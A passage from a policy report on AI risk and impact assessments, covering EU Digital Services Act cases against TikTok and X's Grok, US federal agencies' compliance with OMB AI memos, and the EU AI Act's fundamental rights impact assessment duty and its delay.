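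The Commission's preliminary view was that the programme probably had a critical impact, so TikTok should have completed a full assessment first. It also suspected that TikTok's safeguards were inadequate. It accepted TikTok's commitments and closed the case without ruling on either question, and TikTok did not admit a breach.

The threat of suspension probably caused the withdrawal, since TikTok suspended the programme two days after receiving the threat, and its own assessment had supported the launch. The legal duty to assess still helped, because it gave the Commission grounds to act within weeks. It is much easier to show that a company has not done a required assessment than to show that a new feature has made teenagers addicted, which could take years of data.

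A fuller assessment might have led TikTok to launch the programme with more safeguards. But the Commission concluded that extra safeguards could not effectively remove the risk, because the rewards themselves encouraged people to keep using the app. It considered withdrawal proportionate partly because TikTok had offered no milder commitment that would have worked as well.

This is a partial withdrawal on the scale of outcomes. TikTok removed the programme throughout the EU, but the commitments did not cover other parts of the world or the rest of the TikTok Lite app. The programme was less than a month old and available in only two EU countries, so TikTok gave up little by ending it. The commitments do have a lasting effect. The Commission considers that any feature directly rewarding longer or more regular use of TikTok could have a critical impact, so it expects TikTok to report any such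 feature before launch.

### Grok on X

The Commission's investigation of Grok is a harder test, because it concerns an AI product built into X's social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to show children undressed or in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that people generated and spread on X.

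On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. For Grok, it is examining whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It is also examining whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying the functions that had a critical impact (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

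X had already restricted the tool by then. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* reports that X first limited image generation to subscribers, then announced that no user could edit images of real people in revealing clothing. These restrictions changed the product, at least on paper, but they followed the scandal, so they cannot be credited to a risk assessment before deployment. The announcement also suggests that the editing restriction was technically possible and that X could therefore have considered it before launch.

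Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok or mentioned it as a risk. X may have treated the chatbot as a separate service. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants, and argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, both of which Article 34 covers. The Commission has not yet settled the question, and its answer will affect other platforms that add chatbots.

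Including Grok in the reports might not have been enough. X's reports discussed the protection of minors mainly in terms of age checks and children's access to the platform. In one of them, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". A company that rates a risk as low has little reason to delay a product because of it. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so staff may have had little capacity to act on a warning.

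The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. TikTok ended its case in about a third of that time by giving up a minor programme, but a company is less likely to give up a flagship chatbot. That same week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the existing one. But unlike the existing rule, a ban does not depend on a company first recognising that its product is risky.

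### The quality of annual assessments

In two other recent cases, the Commission has examined assessments that companies did carry out. On 6 November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its "For You" feed could draw people into a "rabbit hole" of similar videos. The feed recommends videos based on what a user has watched, so someone who lingers on videos about sadness or body image may receive many more (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission also found TikTok's measures to reduce this risk insufficient.

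The other case is about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission said that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta's response to BSR had a similar problem, since the company could complete a task without showing that users were better off. If the Commission's preliminary finding stands, it will be strong evidence that a company can report the same risk year after year without fixing it.

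Both findings are preliminary, the companies can contest them, and neither has yet changed a deployment. But the Commission could compare Meta's assessments with evidence from its own investigation, and it has suggested specific remedies, such as verifying who pays for advertisements. Unlike a consultant hired by Meta, the Commission can also fine the company for ignoring its advice.

Platforms publish reports on their DSA assessments, so outsiders have more to read than they do with most HRIAs. But two civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, say the reports contain very little about what the safeguards consist of or achieve, and consider it virtually impossible to judge from them whether the safeguards are effective.

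### The first US deadline

The US rules apply to the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the first version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), in 2024. M-24-10 set minimum practices, including an impact assessment, for AI that affected people's rights or safety, and listed types of AI that agencies should presume did so. An agency had to carry out these practices by 1 December 2024, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using the system.

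This rule is stronger than most of those behind corporate HRIAs, because agencies are supposed to stop using a system they haven't assessed. For example, an agency that never assesses software that helps decide who receives a disability benefit should have to switch it off.

Many agencies asked for more time. Requests were due by 15 October, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 systems. Agencies cited difficulty with independent evaluations, emerging risks and impact assessments. OMB considered each agency's reasons and progress, and how much critical government work might suffer. The last factor favours extensions for the systems an agency depends on most, even though errors in those systems may also affect the most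 people.

The exact share of systems that received extensions is uncertain because counts of AI uses in 2024 differ. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757, while the growth rate in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies about 2,100. The lower figure probably predates late submissions, since the Departments of Transportation and Education were missing from the first combined inventory. FedScoop calculated that about 16% of the uses affected rights or safety. That would be about 340 systems on the higher total and 280 on the lower, so the extensions apparently covered more than half of the systems subject to the rule.

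Most of those extensions probably did not run their full length under the original rule. They would have lasted until about December 2025, but in April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21, which gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet revised requirements. A system that missed the original deadline could therefore stay in use for another 16 months before the new one.

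### The high-impact category

In M-25-21, OMB merged its rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", and changed the criteria. Agencies still had to follow minimum practices for such AI or stop using it. These practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, independent review, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, from early plans to retired systems. It excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's data, gives these figures:

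| What agencies reported | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| High-impact | 445 |
| High-impact, with an impact assessment in place | 37 |
| High-impact, with an impact assessment in progress | 91 |
| High-impact, with no answer about an impact assessment | 317 |
| Presumed high-impact, but found not to be | 110 |
| Retired, out of all 3,611 | 314 |

Only 8% of the high-impact systems had a completed impact assessment on record. But an agency that left the field blank may still have done one, and AI Analytics warns against reading a blank as a "no". Agencies also began publishing their inventories in January 2026, more than two months before the deadline, and only some updated them around April. So the table is better evidence of how little agencies had disclosed than of how many eventually complied.

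FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. Its article *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists six that had fulfilled the requirements: the Departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs (VA), NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. The VA accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact systems. The other five agencies had three or fewer each, so they had much less work to do to comply.

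FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security lagged behind agencies that had updated their inventories and explained their changes. Together, the two departments listed 169 high-impact systems, more than a third of the total. Their work includes federal policing and immigration enforcement, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty.

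A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline entirely, and others were still completing their requirements after it. Under the rule, they should have stopped using any high-impact system that did not comply. FedScoop's account suggests that at least some agencies kept working on the paperwork instead, though they may have paused individual systems without announcing it.

OMB also allows waivers. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) directs agencies to report any they have granted under M-25-21. Neither FedScoop nor AI Analytics gives a total, so it is unclear how many high-impact systems are running under a waiver.

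### Systems that lost the label

An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Agencies decided this about the 110 systems in the table, although OMB presumes systems of those types to be high-impact. Some agencies also removed the high-impact label from other systems around the April deadline.

Many of these decisions depended on whether the AI was the "principal basis" for an agency's decision. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications. The agency could argue that the tool is not the principal basis because the manager chooses whom to hire. But the ranking has eliminated the other 480 applicants without anyone reading their applications.

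Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, thought it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, an easier question to answer. Her test would also cover many more systems, including some that have little effect on the outcome, so agencies would have to spend more time on assessments.

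Some reclassifications are reasonable. NASA first identified three systems as potentially high-impact, then decided after what it called a thorough assessment that they did not meet the criteria. It said that all its AI uses had gone through an impact assessment and that most were still in research. NASA now reports one high-impact system out of 425. For the three reclassified systems, the assessment seems to have changed the label, and with it the rules that applied, but NASA did not report changing or stopping any of them.

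In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, advised agencies in a memo that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes the memo as an attempt to make such tools easier to adopt. If agencies follow the advice, they can use more hiring AI without the impact assessment required for high-impact uses.

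### How many systems did the rule stop?

The only count of stopped uses is the 314 retired systems, and it is weak evidence that the rule works. It covers the whole inventory, and most systems in the inventory were never high-impact. Agencies also retire software because a contract ends, a pilot performs poorly or a newer product replaces it. The available totals do not separate these retirements from those caused by a failed or missing impact assessment.

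About 9% of all listed systems had been retired. At the same rate, about 39 of the 445 high-impact systems would have been retired even without the rule. Showing that the rule had an effect would require a noticeably higher rate among high-impact systems, preferably with a rise around the deadline and a stated reason for each retirement. The published totals don't allow that comparison.

No decision to stop an AI system can yet be traced to an impact assessment, but the true number may be higher than zero. An agency might have dropped a risky system early because the assessment looked like too much work, and recorded it only as retired. Another might have abandoned a plan before it entered the inventory. The rule could also have led agencies to improve systems they kept. AI Analytics counts 45 high-impact systems with testing before deployment and 16 with an established appeal process, but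 the inventory does not show whether agencies added these because of the rule.

Friedler found the 2025 inventory less informative than its predecessor in some respects. The VA had previously described how it was protecting veterans from inappropriate uses of AI, but its new entries contained less detail. She acknowledged that the department might be taking just as much care as before. Since the VA has almost half of all high-impact systems, the missing detail makes the rule's effects much harder to judge.

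The Department of Homeland Security gave itself more room to make exceptions when it updated its AI policy in October 2026. The policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). The officer may not have used this power, and OMB's rules still apply to the department. But an official of the department that wants to use the AI can now set aside the department's own limits on it, whereas TikTok could not excuse itself from the DSA once the Commission disagreed with its assessment.

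## What the EU AI Act will require and whom it leaves out

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies in the EU and some private firms to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. They must send the results to a regulator but do not need its approval, and Article 27 does not oblige them to drop a system if its risks turn out to be grave. Most private companies that use high-risk AI do not have to complete a FRIA. The companies that build it do not have to either, but they have a separate duty to manage risks.

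### Which deployers must do one

Article 27 applies to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under the amended wording, which a compliance website reproduces in *Article 27*, these deployers must assess such a system before using it:

- public bodies, such as a municipality, a police force or a state university;
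- private companies that provide public services, such as a firm that runs social housing for a city;
- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

The Act does not define "public services". Its recitals, which explain the articles but create no duties, mention education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private bus company that screens job applicants with AI could not tell from these examples whether it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

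Public bodies have exemptions too. Article 27 leaves out critical infrastructure, so a publicly owned electricity company need not assess an AI controller in its grid. Nonnecke and Dawson pointed out the same gap in the DPIA. Article 27 also leaves out systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a public hospital could use diagnostic AI in a medical device without doing a FRIA.

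### Deployments outside the duty

Few of the company products discussed so far would have required the customer to carry out a FRIA, even if Article 27 had been in force and the customer had been in the EU.

| Deployment | FRIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit-scoring model, like the one Google declined to build | Yes | The duty covers credit scoring by any organisation |
| Software a police force uses to find wanted people in camera footage | Yes | The police are a public body, and the use is on the high-risk list |
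| Software a retailer uses to rank job applicants | No | The use is high-risk, but the retailer is a private company outside credit and insurance |
| Meta's classifiers for hostile comments | No | Content moderation is not on the high-risk list |
| AI that an army runs on Azure or Nimbus | No | The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

The largest gap is in private employment. Suppose a retailer and a municipality buy the same software to rank job applicants. The Act treats it as high-risk in both cases, but only the municipality must carry out a FRIA. The retailer must still monitor the software and tell applicants about its use, and will probably need a DPIA. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, criticises the FRIA duty's "limited scope" and "minimal procedural safeguards".

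One argument for starting with public bodies is that someone who needs welfare can't apply to a different state, while a rejected job applicant can try another employer. The argument is weaker if many employers buy the same software, because software that wrongly ranks an applicant low at one firm may do the same at the next.

A provider can also remove its customers' duty to do an assessment by deciding that its system is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this for a system in an Annex III area that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but never for one that profiles people. US agencies have avoided assessments by making similar decisions about their own systems, whereas in the EU the provider decides and must record the exemption in a public database.

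### The builder's duty under Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of every high-risk system they sell, whoever buys it. They must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, they must test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance. They must also keep reviewing the risks after the system is on sale.

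This is closer to a pass mark than anything in Article 27. A provider of hiring software would have to set a limit beforehand on the difference in error rates between men and women, and it should not sell a version that exceeds that limit. But the provider chooses the limit. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a European standard with methods for judging whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". For most Annex III uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance, and outside bodies check only some biometric systems.

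Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it gives customers. The provider of a welfare model cannot know how a particular city's caseworkers will treat someone with a high score. The main reason for giving deployers their own assessment duty is that deployers, such as the city, can find this out.

### What a city would have to write

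If a city buys software that scores every welfare application for fraud risk, it should probably treat the system as high-risk. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The vendor couldn't use the exemption for minor tasks, even if the software only selects files for a person to check, because it profiles each applicant. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so under the Act it would have had the duties of both provider and deployer.

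Article 27 lists six items that the assessment must contain.

| Required item | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The software scores each new application; a caseworker reviews those above a threshold and decides whether to investigate |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for a two-year contract |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, their partners and children; especially migrants, single parents and people who move often |
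| The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | Needless home visits, delayed payments and more wrongful flags for some groups |
| How people will oversee the system | Trained caseworkers can overrule a score and must record why |
| What the deployer will do if the harms occur, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager can pause the software; applicants can complain and receive late payments quickly |

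The fourth item depends on information from the vendor. Under Article 13, the vendor's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If the vendor tested the model on another city's applicants, those figures may not hold for local applicants, and Article 27 does not expressly require the city to run its own test.

The list covers less than a good human rights impact assessment. The city does not have to rate how severe or likely each harm is, consider an alternative to the software, or decide whether the benefits justify the interference with people's rights. The Dutch FRAIA covers the last two. Article 27's sixth item covers what the city will do after something goes wrong, and none of the six requires it to decide whether to go ahead.

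The city could also complete the form without speaking to anyone on welfare. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that sets out a participatory method, notes that Recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders, but recitals are not legally binding.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard for public-sector deployers, so authorities in each country may examine a system more rigorously before using it. If that is right, a national ministry could require consultation with affected people and a signed decision on whether to deploy the system. The article regards providers' duties as fully harmonised, which leaves countries much less room to add to them.

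### Before first use and afterwards

The city must finish its FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider. This saves work when two cities use the same model in the same way. But if one city's applicants differ from the other's, or its investigators are more aggressive, a reused assessment could be badly wrong about the risks. The provider also has an interest in describing its own product favourably.

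If the city later considers any of the six items out of date, it must update the information. Article 27 sets no review date, whereas the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to repeat their risk assessments every year. A city that does not measure the system's error rates might never notice that its assessment needs updating, although Article 26 requires it to monitor the system.

### Who sees the assessment

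The city must notify the national regulator that enforces the Act, called the market surveillance authority, and send it the completed template. The regulator may exempt a deployer from this requirement if it has allowed the system onto the market before the usual checks for an exceptional reason, such as an urgent threat to public security.

Under Article 49 and Annex VIII, a public authority that uses a high-risk AI system must register that use in an EU database, with summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) findings and of any data protection impact assessment. The full FRIA can stay private unless the authority publishes it or someone obtains it under freedom of information law. Registrations for policing, migration and border control go into a closed part of the database and do not include the summaries. Private banks and insurers do not have to register their use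 at all, so the public may never learn what their FRIAs found.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the documents from the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. Welfare applicants have no right under the Act to read the FRIA. The city must tell them that it is using the system, and they can complain to the regulator if they think the city has broken the rules.

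### When the risks are grave

Suppose the vendor's tests show that the model wrongly flags 6% of honest applicants born in the country and 12% of those born abroad. The city has to record the risk and plan what to do if it materialises. Article 27 doesn't limit the gap between the two rates, require the city to correct it or prevent the city from launching the system. The city must notify the regulator, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

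Other rules could still stop the system:

- EU data protection law requires the city to consult the data protection authority before it starts if its DPIA finds a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can ban the processing.
- Article 26 of the AI Act requires the city to suspend the system, and to inform the provider and the regulator, if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may pose an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
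- The market surveillance authority can investigate a system that poses such a risk, and order the companies or public bodies responsible to correct or withdraw it.

So the DPIA, although narrower, has a stronger link to a decision than the FRIA. The suspension duty in Article 26 is part of the city's duty to monitor the system, so it will matter mostly after launch. A FRIA could make that duty easier to enforce, because a city that had recorded the gap between 6% and 12% could hardly claim later that it had no reason for concern. But the same prospect of enforcement gives officials an incentive to describe risks vaguely.

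Real-time facial recognition in public places is the one technology that police can use only after completing a FRIA. Article 5 sets this condition and limits the technology to a few serious purposes. A judge or an independent authority must also authorise each use, in advance unless the case is urgent. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, well before the general FRIA duty begins.

The Act also generally requires a provider to get the market surveillance authority's approval for its plan before testing an unreleased Annex III system on real people. Under Article 60, the plan can count as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. This rule might cover a trial like Amsterdam's, in which case the city would need approval for a temporary pilot but not for permanent use.

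### Penalties for skipping it

The Act sets no specific EU-wide fine for breaching Article 27. Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provisions it lists. These include deployers' duties under Article 26, such as suspending a dangerous system, but not the FRIA required by Article 27. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this year, added an item to the list but did not add Article 27.

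Each member state must therefore set its own penalty. It must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but may be a fine, a warning or a non-monetary measure. Member states also decide how far their regulators can fine public bodies, so skipping a FRIA might bring a city a fine in one country and a warning in another.

As a narrow exception, the Omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, fine the companies it directly supervises for breaking any applicable provision, whether or not it is on the list. Those companies include developers that build systems on their own general-purpose models, and deployers in the same corporate group. Few of the deployers that must carry out a FRIA are likely to belong to such a group.

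### The Digital Omnibus

The FRIA duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on the text on 7 May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

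The Omnibus kept the FRIA, which some in industry had proposed removing, but changed how it relates to the DPIA. Under the original wording, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* still displays, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets part of the duty. The new wording allows a deployer to refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

In its FRIA for the welfare model, the city could reuse its DPIA's description of the data it collects and who can read it. If the DPIA didn't cover delayed payments or single parents, the city would still have to cover them in the FRIA, because the new wording allows cross-references only where the DPIA already meets the obligation.

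### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in use before the new date, 2 December 2027, only if its design later changes significantly. A recital to the Omnibus extends this exemption to further copies of the same model. If a vendor sold one copy of a credit-scoring product in November 2027, a bank could apparently buy the unchanged product in 2029 without having to do a FRIA.

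Systems intended for public authorities get a longer transition and must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether this means that systems already in use will need a FRIA. A city that started using a welfare model in 2026 could argue that Article 27 applies only to first use, which had already happened. A regulator could answer that the 2030 deadline would then achieve little for such systems. The city's reading would exempt many of the systems that public bodies now use.

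### A draft template, a year before the deadline

The Act requires the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire for deployers. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on 16 November 2026, more than three months after the assessment duty was originally due to start. The draft follows the six items in Article 27, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. The public can comment until 15 January 2027.

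The Commission also invited deployers to apply by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans an online version. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do a FRIA, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The final notice could settle the questions about the bus company and the older welfare model.

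The guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also unfinished. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission published a draft in May 2026 and that the deadline for the final version is August 2027. That would leave deployers four months before the duty begins to find out whether a borderline system needs a FRIA.

Deployers can use existing methods in the meantime. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, divides the work into five phases. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one form. The template is 64 pages long, so combining the assessments does not necessarily make the work short.

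### Was the delay justified?

The Parliament and Council justified the delay by noting that the technical standards providers need were late and that many countries had been late to set up their regulators. They also argued that applying the rules on time would have raised costs by more than the benefit of keeping the original date. In mid-2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only five countries had formally notified the Commission of a single contact point for supervision, and three more were awaiting final national decisions.

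These reasons are fairly strong for the FRIA. In August 2026 a city would have had no template to submit and perhaps no regulator to send it to. If only the high-risk rules for vendors had been delayed, the city would also have had to write about a system whose vendor was not yet required to give it detailed information. But most of the six items concern the city's own staff, procedures and residents, and Dutch public bodies discussed such questions in 2023 without an EU standard.

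*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position from European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and seven other groups, argues that the EU should have issued guidance on time and funded regulators properly. It calls the delay a political choice that leaves people without safeguards while public services, employers and police adopt more AI. It also warns that vendors now have a reason to release systems before December 2027 to avoid the high-risk rules. The provision on older systems supports that warning, particularly for products sold to private companies.

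*AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the groups behind the joint position, makes the same objections to the delay. ECNL also complained in May that the Commission had consulted mainly companies and had not used the Act's Advisory Forum, which did not yet exist. The forum has since started work and held its second meeting on 16 November, the day the draft template appeared, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

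Both groups welcomed the survival of the FRIA, but EDRi is more worried about the cross-references. ECNL had recommended such references in its own guide, and it stresses that deployers must still assess the effect on fundamental rights. EDRi accepts them where a DPIA covers the same point, but fears that a deployer will claim its DPIA covers everything and skip the rest of the FRIA. It says most organisations concentrate on data security in their DPIAs.

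The template could reduce this risk by including a separate box for describing which groups the system might harm and how. If a city entered only "see DPIA" there, the omission would be easy to spot, though a regulator would still have to read the form and check the reference.

EDRi and ECNL also object to a change in the staff training requirement. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but the Omnibus requires only measures to support that understanding. The two groups think this could weaken FRIAs. The change could also weaken the human oversight that a FRIA describes, since a caseworker who does not understand a fraud score is unlikely to overrule it.

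### Beyond the EU

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. States that join must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether particular uses need a moratorium or a ban, which Article 27 does not require deployers to do. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to address risks from other companies. It excludes national defence and exempts activities that protect national security. Its duties fall on states, so it will affect a particular deployment only through national law.

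The United Kingdom has signed the convention but is outside the EU's AI Act. Its Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses, spent more than a year examining whether existing law protects people's rights from AI. In September 2026, its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. The government does not have to accept these recommendations.

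The committee also objected that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. It wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Article 27 requires deployers to carry out the FRIA, so a small municipality may have to assess a model that only its vendor fully understands. Article 9 makes the vendor responsible for the design, but the municipality will depend on what the vendor chooses to explain.

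## How to tell a substantive review from a documentation exercise

A city can complete the assessment that the AI Act requires and still launch a harmful system, so a finished document is weak evidence that anyone reconsidered the launch. Outsiders can learn more from eight features of the review, such as when it took place, whom it covered and who received its findings. In the documented cases, refusals and withdrawals followed reviews that were free to recommend them, and usually someone involved had the power to impose them. But that power was not enough on its own, since Google signed the Nimbus contract even though its plan for the project gave a senior executive the final say.

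### Timing and scope

A review should come before the company commits itself, because refusing gets more expensive as a project advances. If a police force asks the face-matching company for protest searches before the two sign a contract, the company can refuse and lose one sale. After signing, it may have to break the contract and write off software it has built. An outsider can check the timing by comparing the date of the assessment with the dates of the tender, the contract and the launch.

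Some assessments are done late even where the law requires them early. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries, held in early 2025 and mostly about DPIAs. Five described the assessment as mostly an afterthought, and one said this made things "more difficult to change". The researchers conclude that an assessment done after the key decisions may mainly document them.

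The reviewers must also be free to recommend against launching or selling the product. If a company asks its consultant only how to launch a product responsibly, the consultant will propose safeguards, even for a product that no safeguard could make acceptable. If refusal was a real option, the report states the conditions under which the company should turn down a sale.

A substantive review also covers the riskiest customers, because a company can commission a thorough study of only its less dangerous business. A reader can compare the customers in the report with those in public contracts and press coverage, and check how the company justified any omissions. Staff can also narrow the scope with a screening form. One of the privacy professionals warned against asking only whether a project uses personal data, because staff can answer no and skip the full assessment. Specific questions about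 names or biometric data are harder to evade.

### Evidence and authority

Reviewers need data on how well the product performs and how customers use it. With only policy documents and staff interviews, they can list possible harms but cannot tell how often they happen. For the face-matching service, they would want false-match rates for different groups and search logs showing whether officers had used it on protest crowds. One interviewee told Wairimu and colleagues that, without testing, it was very hard to know whether the answers in an assessment were accurate. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit standard for deciding whether an assessment was good enough.

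A named person or office should be able to stop the launch. If a report addresses its advice to the company as a whole, each department can assume that another will act on it. Two of the 26 interviewees said they stop or block a project when its risks are too high. At another organisation, when staff cannot reduce a high risk in time, they refer it to senior leaders, who must formally accept it. This leaves a record of who accepted the risk, but does not by itself stop the project.

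### Affected people, public answers and penalties

People harmed by a product know things its makers do not, such as how long it takes to clear your name after a false match, but assessors seldom ask them. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed the people whose data an organisation processes, 11 said those people rarely or never took part in assessments. Some blamed cost or confidentiality, and one said that clients "didn't see the reason to include" them.

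AI companies do consult outsiders, but mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to customers and legal compliance. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) found this in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, for which they surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Police officers who test the face-matching software can report that its search screen is confusing, but they are unlikely to know how it affects the people arrested because of it.

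With public tracking, the company answers each recommendation and later reports what it did, which makes it harder to drop advice unnoticed. One consultant told Wairimu and colleagues that a completed assessment is set aside and eventually forgotten. Some interviewees check whether organisations have put the safeguards in place, while others have little or no way of finding out. Ten of the 21 who discussed publication said organisations do not publish the assessments, and five said they published theirs.

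A penalty for ignoring the result matters most when following the advice would cost money. Seven of the 26 interviewees thought data protection authorities enforced the rules weakly, often because nobody followed up on completed assessments.

A company can also be penalized for refusing. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its AI systems and asked for limits on autonomous weapons targeting and mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by declaring the company a national security risk, and Anthropic sued, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Retreat or respect?*. Other vendors will probably remember this when a government customer rejects their conditions.

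### The cases compared

The table shows which of the eight marks each of the main cases has and where it falls on the scale of outcomes. A question mark means that the public record is inconclusive.

| Review | Early | Free to refuse | Riskiest customers or uses | Data | Power to stop | Affected people | Public tracking | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's celebrity tool | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Partly | No | Limits and design changes |
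| Google's Nimbus contract | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Yes | ? | No | No | No change on the main advice |
| Microsoft's police study | No | Partly | No | No | ? | Partly | No | No | Policies or training at most |
| Microsoft's inquiry into Israeli military use | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partial withdrawal |
| Meta's study of Israel and Palestine | No | ? | Yes | Partly | ? | Partly | Yes | No | Design changes |
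| Internal reviews of credit scoring (Google) and police patrols (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | No | No | Refusal |
| Axon's ethics board on face matching | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Partly | Yes | No | Refusal for about six years |
| Fifteen Dutch FRAIA pilots | Rarely | Partly | ? | No | Often unclear | Rarely | No | No | No change reported |
| Amsterdam's welfare pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Full withdrawal |
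| EU case on TikTok Lite | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Partial withdrawal |
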